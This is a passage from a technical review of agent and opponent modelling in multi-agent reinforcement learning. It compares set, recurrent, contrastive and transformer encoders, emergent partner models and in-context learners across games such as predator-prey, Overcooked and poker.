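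The reward encoder uses the same kind of contrastive loss as Tang and colleagues' version. At each moment $t$, it has to use its embedding to pick out the sum of the next $K$ rewards from a set that also includes sums that followed other moments. $K$ ranged from 2 in poker to 10 in football. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues replaced this loss with ordinary squared error in a predator-prey game, performance fell noticeably. Matching the full sequence of rewards instead of the sum made little difference.

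They also give a theoretical reason for training on rewards. Let $\mathbf r$ be the next $K$ rewards, $o$ the observer's current observation and $G$ its return. Write $\mathbb{H}$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I(z;\mathbf r)$ for the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces the uncertainty about $\mathbf r$. Then

$$\mathbb{H}(G \mid o,z) \le \mathbb{H}(\mathbf r)-I(z;\mathbf r)+C$$

where $C$ is the uncertainty about rewards after the first $K$, which doesn't depend on $z$. The more an embedding reveals about the next rewards, the lower this limit on the uncertainty about the return. When most of the return arrives later, $C$ is large and the limit means little.

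The inequality also doesn't require $z$ to contain anything about the opponent. A striker in front of an empty goal can expect a reward whoever the other team is. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could identify the opponent from the reward embedding. Its accuracy was well above chance in all three games, and higher than with embeddings from an untrained encoder of the same design. The reward embeddings evidently captured differences between opponents without any opponent labels.

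To compare the targets, the researchers gave each embedding on its own to an agent that learned with PPO. They used four environments:

- In predator-prey, the observer is the prey. It earns 1 for touching exactly one predator and loses 1 for touching several, and it can see predators only at close range. The reward embedding was the best of the four.
- In level-based foraging, two agents collect food on a grid and have to cooperate on the larger items. The reward embedding was again the best.
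- In a football scenario with six computer-controlled opponents, the embedding trained on the opponents' actions was highly competitive, although it generally did poorly elsewhere.
- In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the reward embedding struggled. The embeddings trained on the opponent's observations and on future states did best.

Kuhn poker is probably hard for the reward embedding because the rewards depend so much on luck. A hand lasts two or three steps and is worth one or two points, and whoever holds the higher card wins unless someone folds. The next two rewards may therefore depend more on the deal than on the opponent. The observer most needs to know the hidden card, which the opponent's observation contains.

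No single target worked well in every environment, so MIX combines the embeddings from all four. It converts them to a common size and takes a weighted average, with separate weights for each entry of the vector. A small network, trained together with the observer's policy, sets the weights, so the combination depends on which information helps the observer earn more reward. MIX matched the best single embedding in predator-prey and beat all four in foraging and football. In Kuhn poker it was slightly behind the embedding trained on the opponent's observations. The reward encoder had the most influence on the combined vector in two of the four environments, but the other encoders also contributed, mostly between 10% and 45% each.

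The advantage over earlier methods was clearest when the opponents differed a lot from one another. All methods did worse against opponents absent from training, though MIX still generally matched or beat the others. The four encoders add some computing time. In predator-prey, choosing an action took 5.2 milliseconds instead of 1.8 for an agent without an opponent model, and training took 4.3 hours instead of 3.2.

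The poker result reflects a general disadvantage of training on rewards, which are often noisy. Suppose an observer beats one opponent 60% of the time and another 50%. After 100 matches against each, the standard error of each win rate is about five percentage points, so the results alone barely distinguish the two opponents.

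## The case for keeping the order of events

Whether an encoder trains on actions or on values, it cannot learn from the order of events if its input is an unordered set. This does no harm if the modelled agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the recorded state. Supporters of trajectory encoders argue that many agents don't meet these conditions. People remember how others have treated them. They also do things in stages, so someone in a corridor may be looking for a key at one moment and carrying it to a door a minute later. And an observer often catches only glimpses of the other agent and has to work out what happened in between. An unordered set discards evidence about what the agent remembers, which stage it has reached and what it did unobserved.

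### Two opponents with the same record

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One possible opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the observer's previous move. Another flips a coin in every round.

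Suppose the observer starts by cooperating at random half the time. Tit-for-tat copies these moves one round late, so it also cooperates about half the time. If each sample contains only the opponent's action, the observer can't distinguish tit-for-tat from an opponent that cooperates at random half the time. Reading the opponent's actions in order wouldn't help, because a delayed copy of random moves is just as random. To tell the two apart, the observer has to compare each of the opponent's moves with the observer's own move in the previous round.

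The best responses are opposite. The table gives the observer's average payoff per round in a long game.

| Observer's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against the coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 3 |
| Alternate | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Steady defection earns 5 in the first round against tit-for-tat, but 1 in every later round. If the two opponents are equally common and the observer can't tell them apart, its best fixed plan is to alternate, which earns an average of 2.375 a round, compared with 3 if it can tell them apart.

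The observer can soon identify the opponent by comparing each of the opponent's moves with its own previous move. Tit-for-tat always matches and the coin-flipper matches half the time, so five matches in a row turn even odds into 32 to 1 in favour of tit-for-tat, and a single mismatch rules it out. Random play earns 2.25 points a round against either opponent, so over five rounds the observer scores only about 0.6 points less than it would by alternating. The right plan then earns an average of about 0.6 points more per round than alternating.

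### Putting the past into the state

A set encoder can handle this example if each sample includes the observer's previous move as part of the state. Tit-for-tat then produces only two kinds of sample, cooperation after the observer cooperated and defection after the observer defected, while the coin-flipper produces all four combinations about equally often. Both policies now depend only on the recorded state, so the order of the samples no longer matters.

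In principle, one can always treat the whole history as the state. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) mentions this option but limits every player's memory to the last $M$ rounds, which turns the repeated game into a Markov game of manageable size. It also shows that, under certain conditions, limited-memory strategies can closely approximate those with unlimited memory.

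The amount of data needed rises quickly with $M$, as it does for tables of counts. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are about a million possible histories of ten rounds. In a record of 1,000 rounds of varied play, most of these histories would appear once or not at all, so the observer would have to rely on the network $\phi$ to learn which histories are alike.

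The designer also has to choose the window length $M$, and for some opponents no value is large enough. Suppose an opponent forgives the first nine defections and starts punishing at the tenth. A window of any fixed length will miss some of these defections if they are far enough apart. A single number, the running count of defections, would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know to record it.

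A recurrent encoder can learn such a summary by itself. It keeps a vector $h_t$ and updates it with each new event $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Training can make one entry of $h_t$ act as the count of defections if this improves the predictions. But training is not guaranteed to find the right summary, especially if the important event happened hundreds of steps before it affected anything.

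### When the observer has only its own history

Order can matter even if the modelled agent has no memory, because the observer may not see its states and actions. Suppose a tagger glimpses a runner near the north corner and then in the middle of the field. The runner is probably heading south. If the glimpses came in the opposite order, the runner would probably be heading north.

To see why a set is no longer enough, let $O(o \mid s)$ be the probability that the observer gets observation $o$ in state $s$. For a candidate policy $\mu$, let $\alpha_t(s)$ be the joint probability of the observations up to time $t$ and the current state $s$, given the observer's own actions. One can calculate it step by step:

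$$\alpha_{t+1}(s') = O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\sum_s \alpha_t(s)\sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a_t,b)$$

Summing the final $\alpha_n(s)$ over all states gives the probability of the whole history under $\mu$. When the states and actions were visible, this probability was a product with one factor of $\mu$ for each sample, so the order of the samples didn't matter. Here the hidden states connect each step to the next, so shuffling the observations generally changes the probability.

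The exact calculation requires a list of candidate policies and the rules of the game, and it is slow when there are many states. A recurrent network also works step by step and can learn to approximate the calculation. *RecBayes* (2025), for example, trains a recurrent classifier to identify from partial observations which known team an agent has joined and which task the team is working on.

### LIAM: predicting what the other agent sees

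The best-known method of this kind is Local Information Agent Modelling, or LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) introduced in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its recurrent encoder receives only the observer's own observations $o$ and actions $a$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the modelled agent's current observation $\tilde o_t$ and action $b_t$ from the embedding:

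$$z_t = f(o_{1:t},\,a_{1:t-1}), \qquad L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big\lVert \hat o(z_t)-\tilde o_t\big\rVert^2-\log\hat\mu(b_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the length of the episode. Training requires the other agent's observations and actions, which a simulator can supply. After training, the observer no longer needs the decoder and can run the encoder on its own history. A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives $z_t$ and the current observation. The rewards train this policy but not the encoder.

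LIAM's decoder doesn't receive the modelled agent's state, unlike the decoder in Grover and colleagues' method. The embedding therefore has to describe the agent's current situation as well as its policy, and the embedding changes at every step. When Papoudakis and colleagues plotted the embeddings, each policy formed several clusters instead of one.

One of the three environments used to test LIAM was a cooperative game called double speaker-listener. Two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They send each other messages, and different partners use different codes. Because the partner sees the observer's colour, LIAM learns to infer that colour to reconstruct the partner's observation. After ten steps, it identified both the observer's colour and the partner's action with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode, a red observer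 at first inferred that it was blue and headed for the blue landmark. It then tried several different messages, saw how its partner reacted, and turned towards the red landmark.

The other environments were level-based foraging and predator-prey. In each, Papoudakis and colleagues used ten fixed policies for the other agents. They compared LIAM with a version whose encoder received the other agent's actual trajectory, and with a recurrent agent that had no separate model. In all three environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the fully informed version than to those of the agent without a model.

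This result is limited evidence for keeping the order, because the agent without a model also had a recurrent network and so read events in order too. LIAM added training on the other agent's observations and actions. When Papoudakis and colleagues used the observer's own next observation and action as the training targets instead, returns in double speaker-listener fell below those of every other variant they tried. Removing either the other agent's observations or its actions from the targets also lowered returns considerably. The modelled agent's fixed policies depended only on its current observation. The experiments therefore show what an observer can recover from a limited view, but they don't test whether LIAM can model an agent whose actions depend on what it observed earlier.

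A simpler option is to train the recurrent network to identify the partner's policy. In double speaker-listener, this worked nearly as well as LIAM with ten policies but much worse with 100. It is hard to learn a good response to each of 100 separate labels, whereas an embedding that contains the partner's message and observation is useful whichever policy the partner follows.

Papoudakis and colleagues measured these returns against the same policies they had used in training. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the idea, does test strong generalisation, with five opponents for training and five for testing. They first illustrated the method with a 25-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that either always defected or played tit-for-tat. In four larger games, a version that used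 the opponent's trajectory got higher returns against familiar opponents than one that used only the observer's history. But in two of those games, the version using the opponent's trajectory did poorly against new opponents, which suggests that it had learned details specific to the training opponents. The two versions also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the source of the information may not explain the whole difference. In the same two games, leaving rewards and end-of-episode signals out of the observer's history made little difference against familiar opponents but lowered returns against new ones.

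LIAM can work only if the other agent's behaviour affects what the observer sees. Otherwise, as Papoudakis and colleagues point out, the encoder learns an average over everything the agent might be doing. *SLICR* (2026), which trains a similar encoder to also predict future actions, notes that different strategies may look identical in the observer's history. A better network can't solve this problem, but the observer can sometimes act to reveal the difference, as in the colour example.

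*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses LIAM's design in one of its baselines, POAM, where each agent has an encoder and decoder of this kind. However, LIAM does not always outperform a plain recurrent agent. *JaxAHT* (2026) compares the two with unfamiliar teammates, equal training budgets and separately tuned settings. LIAM did no better in two versions of level-based foraging, much worse in a small version of the card game Hanabi, and better in one of two kitchen layouts from the cooking game Overcooked. *JaxAHT* suggests that LIAM helped there because cooks need to take complementary roles, such as carrying onions and delivering dishes, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to another.

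### Learning without the other agent's data

A simulator can supply the other agent's observations, but they are not easy to get when that agent is a person. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use only the observer's observations, even in training. Their method, CLAM, cuts two random windows from the same episode and blanks out some of the steps in one of them. A contrastive loss like Tang and colleagues' trains the encoder to match the two windows and distinguish them from windows of other episodes. The other agent keeps the same policy throughout an episode, so its habits are one thing the two windows share.

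CLAM uses a transformer and attention pooling, much like the Set Transformer, but adds to each observation an encoding of its position in time. This lets even a network that ignores the order of its inputs recover the order of events. A set encoder can therefore in principle do the same work as a recurrent network, provided the samples carry information about time.

Ma and colleagues tested how soon the embedding revealed the opponents' policy in a predator-prey game with ten possible combinations of predator policies. They froze the encoder and trained a classifier on its output. Accuracy was 10% at the start of an episode, no better than guessing. It rose to about 60% after ten steps, nearly 80% after 20, and over 90% by the end of the 50-step episode. The observer also earned more reward on average with CLAM than with LIAM in both this game and level-based foraging.

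Replacing attention pooling with averaging lowered returns in predator-prey and made the policies harder to separate. At the end of an episode, the ratio of distances within a policy to distances between policies was 0.74 with attention and 0.82 with averaging. Both versions had the time information, so the difference reflects how the network weighted the steps.

CLAM's training task doesn't quite match its purpose. It treats any two episodes as different, but with ten equally common policies, about one pair in ten has the same policy, and the loss pushes those embeddings apart too. The encoder can also match windows by anything else that stays constant during an episode, such as the food levels in level-based foraging. The classifier's high accuracy shows that the predator-prey embeddings contained the policy, but they may also have contained much other information about the episode.

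### Looking up the past instead of compressing it

A recurrent encoder retains or discards information from each observation before later observations show what is relevant. For example, a robot following someone through a building may see a key on a table and only later learn that the person needs it. If the network's vector has not retained the key's position, the network can no longer use it.

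Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, avoid this by storing a separate memory for each step. Their system, ToMMY, processes an agent's past episodes with a recurrent network. For every step $i$ it saves a key $k_i$, which describes the episode up to that point, and a value $v_i$. In one version the value also includes information about what happened next. To make a prediction, ToMMY selects the ten moments of the current episode that most resemble the present and uses each as a query $q$:

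$$\bar v = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\cos(q,k_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q,k_j)/\beta}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A smaller $\beta$ makes the lookup more selective. If one stored key matches the query perfectly and 100 others are perpendicular to it, the match gets about 3% of the weight with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. The formula is the same as for attention pooling, except that the query comes from the current situation, so the same record can yield a different summary each time the observer needs one.

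ToMMY then gives more weight to the queries that matter most for the current prediction. It also keeps a character vector like ToMnet's.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ToMMY in a gridworld of connected rooms where the light is on only in the room the agent occupies. In the hardest test, the agent first passes through a room of keys and a room of irrelevant balls. It then reaches a box whose colour shows which key it needs. While the agent is on its way back, the keys may swap places without its knowledge. When the agent re-enters the key room, the observer can see where the keys are now and has to predict where the agent will go. To do this, the observer must remember the colour of the box and where the keys were at the beginning.

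ToMMY predicted the agent's future positions more accurately than ToMnet. In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues show, ToMMY's attention focused on the first visit to the key room and the visit to the box. These agents act on memories, unlike the policies in the LIAM experiments, so the results are more direct evidence that an observer benefits from access to particular past events. But ToMnet also reads each episode in order, so the comparison is between two ways of remembering a sequence. Some of the improvement also came from rebalancing the training data rather than from ToMMY's memory. Agents rarely picked things up in the original data, so only versions trained on a rebalanced sample of actions learned to predict when they would.

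### TransAM: a transformer for the observer's history

*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) combines LIAM's training targets with a transformer. At each step, the network receives one vector each for the observer's previous reward, previous action and current observation. It processes the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ vectors, through four layers with four attention heads each. The output for the latest observation becomes the embedding. As in LIAM, a decoder uses this embedding to reconstruct the other agents' current observations and actions during training, and the observer's policy receives it as an extra input. The encoder and the policy learn at the same time.

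Wallace and colleagues trained the observer for 10 million steps in each of four environments and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The environments were predator-prey, Overcooked, level-based foraging and a navigation task in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In each, the other agents drew their policies from a fixed set.

TransAM matched or exceeded the returns of an "oracle" that received the other agents' actual observations and actions. LIAM did about as well. Extra information can't lower the best possible return, so where TransAM beat the oracle, its input must have been easier to learn from. TransAM's predictions improved during an episode, fastest in Overcooked, where its lead over the other methods was also largest. In level-based foraging, it had trouble predicting the other agent and didn't clearly outperform the alternatives.

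Accurate predictions did not always lead to high returns. A transformer trained on imitation and a contrastive loss was among the best at predicting actions, but it had the lowest returns in most environments. LIAM predicted actions less accurately but had much higher returns.

Wallace and colleagues also changed parts of TransAM in the navigation task, with the following results. Returns are negative because the task penalises distance from the landmarks.

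| Version | Return | Accuracy in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full TransAM | −48.76 | 85.72% |
| One combined vector per step | −48.94 | 78.68% |
| Average of all outputs instead of the latest | −49.37 | 61.67% |
| Decoder predicts only actions | −49.93 | 72.08% |

Averaging the outputs reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points but reduced the return by only about 1%. Wallace and colleagues conclude that recent events are more informative about the other agents' policies. But the decoder has to reconstruct what the others are doing now, and an average over the whole window blurs the present situation even if it preserves the policy, which could also explain the drop in accuracy. The observer's own policy gets the current observation separately, which may be why its return hardly changed. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that averaging destroyed information about who the other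 agents were.

The version that predicted only actions had the lowest return, although it predicted them better than the averaging version did. This agrees with the LIAM experiments, in which reconstructing the other agent's observations also helped.

### A separate place for the teammate

In all these systems, the model of the other agent is an extra input to a policy. One could also build it into a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will change so that the agent can practise in imagined episodes. Most world models treat teammates as part of the environment. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes dividing the model's internal state into two parts:

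$$z_t = \big[z_t^{\text{env}},\; z_t^{\text{team}}\big]$$

One decoder reconstructs the agent's observation from $z_t^{\text{env}}$, and another predicts the teammate's next action from $z_t^{\text{team}}$. Another loss term penalizes changes in $z_t^{\text{team}}$ that the model could not have predicted from the previous step. The agent could then simulate the same kitchen with different partners by sampling several values of $z_t^{\text{team}}$.

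Leroy-Stone presents this as a proposal and reports no experiments. The two parts might not stay separate, because the agent's observation usually includes the teammate's visible movements. $z_t^{\text{env}}$ therefore has to represent those movements too, and nothing in the proposed losses stops it from also storing the teammate's habits.

Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) tested a related design in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their world model includes a transformer that predicts the teammates' actions from the history of one agent's encoded observations, and the agent uses these predictions when it chooses its own action. Removing the predictor lowered the win rate from 83% to 65% in a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on each side, and from 65% to zero in one with eight. Removing it made almost no difference in a cooperative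 version of Pong (54.5 with the predictor and 56.3 without), and Deihim and colleagues suggest this is because a Pong player mainly needs to follow the ball.

The StarCraft results show that predicting teammates can be very valuable in a world model when many agents have to coordinate. But the teammates were learning alongside the agent, and the system had no separate vector for a teammate's lasting character. No one has yet tested whether such a vector would help an agent work with an unfamiliar partner, as Leroy-Stone hopes.

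## The case for no separate model of the other agent

Leroy-Stone's proposal would devote part of the agent's network to modelling its teammate. The opposite view is that an agent needs only a memory and a variety of training partners, with no special component for modelling other agents and no loss that trains it to describe them. If knowing something about a partner would raise the agent's reward, training for reward should teach the agent to find it out and remember it.

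The argument starts from the information available during play. An encoder computes its vector $z_t = f(h_t)$ from the history $h_t$, which contains everything the agent has observed and done. A policy that uses this vector is therefore also a policy that uses the history:

$$\pi(a \mid o_t, z_t) = \pi\big(a \mid o_t, f(h_t)\big)$$

So an agent with a good enough memory could match any agent that has an encoder, unless the encoder has records that the agent lacks, as in the game of tag. The agent trains to maximise its average return over a population of partners $p(\mu)$:

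$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi,\mu\Big]$$

The agent doesn't know which $\mu$ it is facing. If different partners require different responses, it can do well with all of them only by using the history as evidence of which one it faces.

Training for reward also gives the agent a reason to look for evidence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, five rounds of random play lowered the observer's score by less than a point, but what they revealed about the opponent would raise it by nearly 60 points in a game of 100 rounds. An encoder that only learns to predict has no influence on the agent's actions, so it can't learn to probe this way.

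However, an agent that could learn something from reward won't necessarily do so, because rewards are often much rarer than actions to predict.

### Cooks with different skills

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether reward is enough in Overcooked, where two agents share a kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they serve. The two jobs are preparing ingredients and serving soup. The researchers gave the learning agent an extra action that set which job its partner was doing.

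Each partner had a separate cooldown for each job, the number of time steps it had to wait between actions. A partner could therefore be quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. In training, the researchers drew both cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. In testing, they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, so most combinations were new. The learning agent always had a cooldown of 2. It was a recurrent network with 128 memory units, trained with PPO on the shared reward plus small early bonuses for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

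Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the full agent with three others: one without memory, one with memory that trained with only one partner, and one that trained with all the partners but couldn't choose their jobs. Across five kitchen layouts, the full agent earned more reward than the first two. It also more reliably gave partners the job they were faster at.

To find out what the agents remembered, the researchers used linear probes, which are single-layer classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal state. They recorded each agent's memory with 46 partners, in 20 episodes per partner and layout. They trained the probes on 16 of these episodes to identify the partner's speed at each job, then tested them on the other four. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for every agent, but it was highest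 for the full agent and much lower for the one that couldn't choose its partners' jobs.

This is the condition in the paper's title, "But Only When It Matters". An agent that can assign jobs needs to know who is good at what. If it can't assign them, its best action depends much less on the partner's speeds, so remembering them adds little to its reward. Similarly, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

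The probes show that the memory contained information about the partner, but they don't show that the agent used it. The agent trained with one partner never had a reason to tell partners apart, yet its memory revealed more about their speeds than the memory of the agent without control over jobs. Some of this information is probably a by-product of tracking events in the kitchen. The probes were also trained and tested on the same partners, so their accuracy doesn't measure strong generalisation.

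Another experiment is better evidence that the agent used what it remembered. The researchers trained an agent with partners whose speeds sometimes changed during an episode, then tested it with partners that were faster at preparing ingredients for the first 300 steps and faster at serving for the next 300. Soup production fell after the change and then recovered, because the agent moved its partner to the other job. An agent might do this by reacting to whatever was piling up in the kitchen, without representing anyone's speed, although the agent without memory also saw the kitchen and assigned jobs less well in the main experiment.

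Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that saw only their own square and what they were holding. The partners in this experiment differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, a blind agent with memory produced an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. An agent can evidently learn to adjust to a partner's competence using only the effects of the partner's actions.

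None of these experiments included an agent with a dedicated encoder, so they show that partner models can emerge without one, but not that these models are as good as those trained for the purpose. *JaxAHT* compared plain PPO with LIAM and with MeLIBA, which also gives the policy a learned vector describing the teammate. Neither did better than plain PPO in level-based foraging, and both did much worse in the small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* suggests that the plain agent already modelled its teammates as well as these games required, and that the extra loss interfered with learning to earn reward.

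In Overcooked, however, MeLIBA clearly outperformed plain PPO in both layouts. This counts against the view that no separate model is needed, because Overcooked is the game in which Mon-Williams and colleagues found emergent models. Their agent could assign jobs directly, which may have made a partner's abilities unusually easy to learn from reward. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) also supports using an explicit model in this kind of game. Its agent, which models the partner's strategy, scored higher in most layouts than one trained as a best response to the whole population of partners.

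### Adapting without changing the weights

A transformer, unlike a recurrent network, can take the recent history itself as input, called its context. The weights stay fixed during play, but the output changes as the context grows.

Suppose an attention layer compares the present situation with earlier ones and averages what the other agent did in them. If the other agent is a runner who has reached fork A, the layer outputs how often that runner has turned left there, which might be 0.9 for one runner and 0.1 for another. The weights are the same for both runners. They encode a general procedure for using a history, and the context supplies the facts about each runner. When a model uses its context in this way to earn more reward, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

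The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, learns such a procedure by imitation. Each training example contains a history $h$ with some partner $\mu$, a state $s$, and the action $a^*_\mu(s)$ that an expert on that partner would take. The network learns to predict the expert's action. The expected loss is lowest when the network outputs the correct probabilities given the history:

$$\pi(a \mid h,s) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\,\mathbb{1}\big[a^*_\mu(s)=a\big]$$

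In the prisoner's dilemma, the expert cooperates with tit-for-tat and defects against the coin-flipper. If both opponents are equally common and the observer played randomly in the history, the ideal network cooperates with probability 0.5 at first. This probability rises to 0.67 after one opponent move that matches the observer's previous move, and to 0.97 after five such moves. The network in effect applies Bayes' rule without a list of types or a separate encoder.

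Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a transformer to imitate the process of learning. The transformer learns to predict each next action in the histories of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which run from their first unskilled episodes to their later skilled ones. To predict an agent's later actions from its earlier ones, the transformer has to reproduce the agent's improvement. If it succeeds, it should also improve from episode to episode with a new partner.

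### Taking advantage of weak poker players

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an early attempt to train a single transformer to exploit any opponent using the history of play. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) gives detailed results for Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Its baseline was an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat in the long run but doesn't adapt to weak opponents.

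Caen and colleagues created the opponents by distorting this equilibrium. Wherever it mixes several actions, they shifted the probabilities to produce one of six styles, each in a moderate and a strong version. The "maniac", for example, raises too often, and the "over-caller" rarely folds. They measured each opponent's exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium value a best response would win per hand. It ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds, the standard betting unit.

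StratFormer first learned to imitate the equilibrium and then to predict the opponents' actions. In the last phase, it learned from a mixture of two targets, the equilibrium strategy $\pi_{\text{eq}}$ and the best response $a_{\text{BR}}$ to the current opponent:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = \lambda\,\text{CE}(\pi_{\text{eq}},\pi) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(a_{\text{BR}},\pi), \qquad \lambda = 0.35\,\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\Big)$$

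Here CE is the cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in behavioural cloning, and $\varepsilon$ is the opponent's exploitability. The equilibrium has a weight of 0.175 for an opponent with $\varepsilon = 0.20$, and only the best response counts for opponents with $\varepsilon$ of 0.40 or more. During play, StratFormer had to infer the opponent's style from the hands played so far. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand against the equilibrium player, which also appeared in training, and against some of the distorted test opponents, which did not.

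| Opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer | Equilibrium strategy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.086 | −0.037 | −0.050 |
| Over-caller, moderate | 0.23 | −0.165 | 0.006 | −0.171 |
| Over-caller, strong | 0.53 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Loose-aggressive, strong | 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.027 | 0.193 |
| Maniac, strong | 1.26 | 0.839 | 0.018 | 0.821 |

StratFormer won about two thirds of what a best response would win against the strong maniac, but only about 4% against the strong over-caller. The average gain over the 12 distorted opponents was 0.106, or about 0.04 without the strong maniac. Against the moderate over-caller, StratFormer did much worse than the equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. They conclude that modelling an opponent accurately is not enough if the policy hasn't learned how to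 respond.

StratFormer only partly supports the view. A single transformer models the opponent and chooses the actions, but one of its losses trains it to predict the opponent. It also receives running counts of the opponent's folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. When Caen and colleagues reduced the weight of the prediction loss in the last phase of training from 0.5 to 0.2, the average gain fell to 0.061 and the result against the equilibrium player worsened to −0.283. These figures come from one short evaluation, but they suggest that the prediction loss was useful.

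Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, train an agent with PPO against strong and weak opponents and earlier copies of itself. A separate transformer turns each past hand into a vector and then combines the vectors. The whole agent, including this transformer, learns only from its winnings, with no loss for predicting opponents and no hand-made statistics.

In Leduc, the agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak opponents it had trained with, but 0.54 when Murgoci and colleagues hid the past hands from it. Against 12 weak opponents absent from training, it won 1.16 with the past hands and 0.52 without them. A baseline that never saw past hands, and trained only against strong versions of itself, also won about 0.5, so the agent's lower winnings don't seem to come from playing unusually badly without an input it had learned to rely on. The agent had therefore learned to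 use an opponent's record without a training loss specifically for that. Most of the new opponents were variations on familiar styles, such as a slightly less aggressive maniac, so the test of strong generalisation was fairly mild. The winnings also can't be compared with StratFormer's, because the two agents faced different opponents.

### A hundred episodes without improvement

The most negative evidence comes from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with teammates it has not trained with or agreed a plan with. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested in-context learners in OvercookedV2. This game is harder than the original Overcooked because each cook sees only the five-by-five area around itself and the recipe changes after every correct delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong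 one loses 20.

The training data came from 80 teammates that had learned by reinforcement learning. For each teammate, Jing and colleagues trained a PPO agent from scratch and recorded its progress. They kept about 150 million steps from the runs that improved most. AD and DPT learned from these recordings, then played 100 episodes with each test teammate.

The test teammates followed hand-written rules and belonged to four families. On average, they chose a different action from the training teammates in more than half of all situations. In order of how much they could do without help, the families were:

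- recipe-aware agents, which look up the current recipe and try to follow it
- territorial agents, which mostly stay in their own part of the kitchen
- assembly-line agents, which specialise in jobs such as fetching ingredients or delivering dishes
- utility-greedy agents, which do whatever currently seems most valuable

The next table gives average returns. The first four rows are averages over six layouts that also occurred in training, and "random" is an agent that acts at random.

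| Teammates | AD | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territorial | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly-line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All four, familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| All four, two new layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The return depended far more on the teammate than on the algorithm. Utility-greedy teammates delivered about two dishes per episode in most layouts even when their partner acted at random. Returns also stayed flat over the 100 episodes, with almost the same average over the last 20 as over the first 20.

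Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. The most informative was giving the models their teammates' true actions, which a cook with a limited view often can't see. On familiar layouts, AD's average return rose from 8.1 to 9.0, but on new layouts it fell from 2.6 to −0.5, and returns still didn't improve from one episode to the next. Larger networks helped a little, and replacing AD's transformer with a recurrent network made almost no difference. With new teammates that had learned in the same way as the training teammates, returns were somewhat higher but still hardly improved during play, so the unfamiliar style of the hand-written teammates can't be the whole explanation.

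Jing and colleagues conclude that the models failed to infer the teammate's policy from the history and played much the same way with every teammate. They argue that the models couldn't extract the relevant information from their inputs, since providing the true actions didn't solve the problem. They recommend explicit modules for inferring the teammate's policy, but they didn't test one in this benchmark.

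Some layouts may also have left little room for improvement, but Jing and colleagues don't report what a best response would earn with these teammates. This can't explain the results in a tall, narrow kitchen where AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random actions scored 0. Both models had the penalties they had received in their contexts and still didn't change their behaviour.

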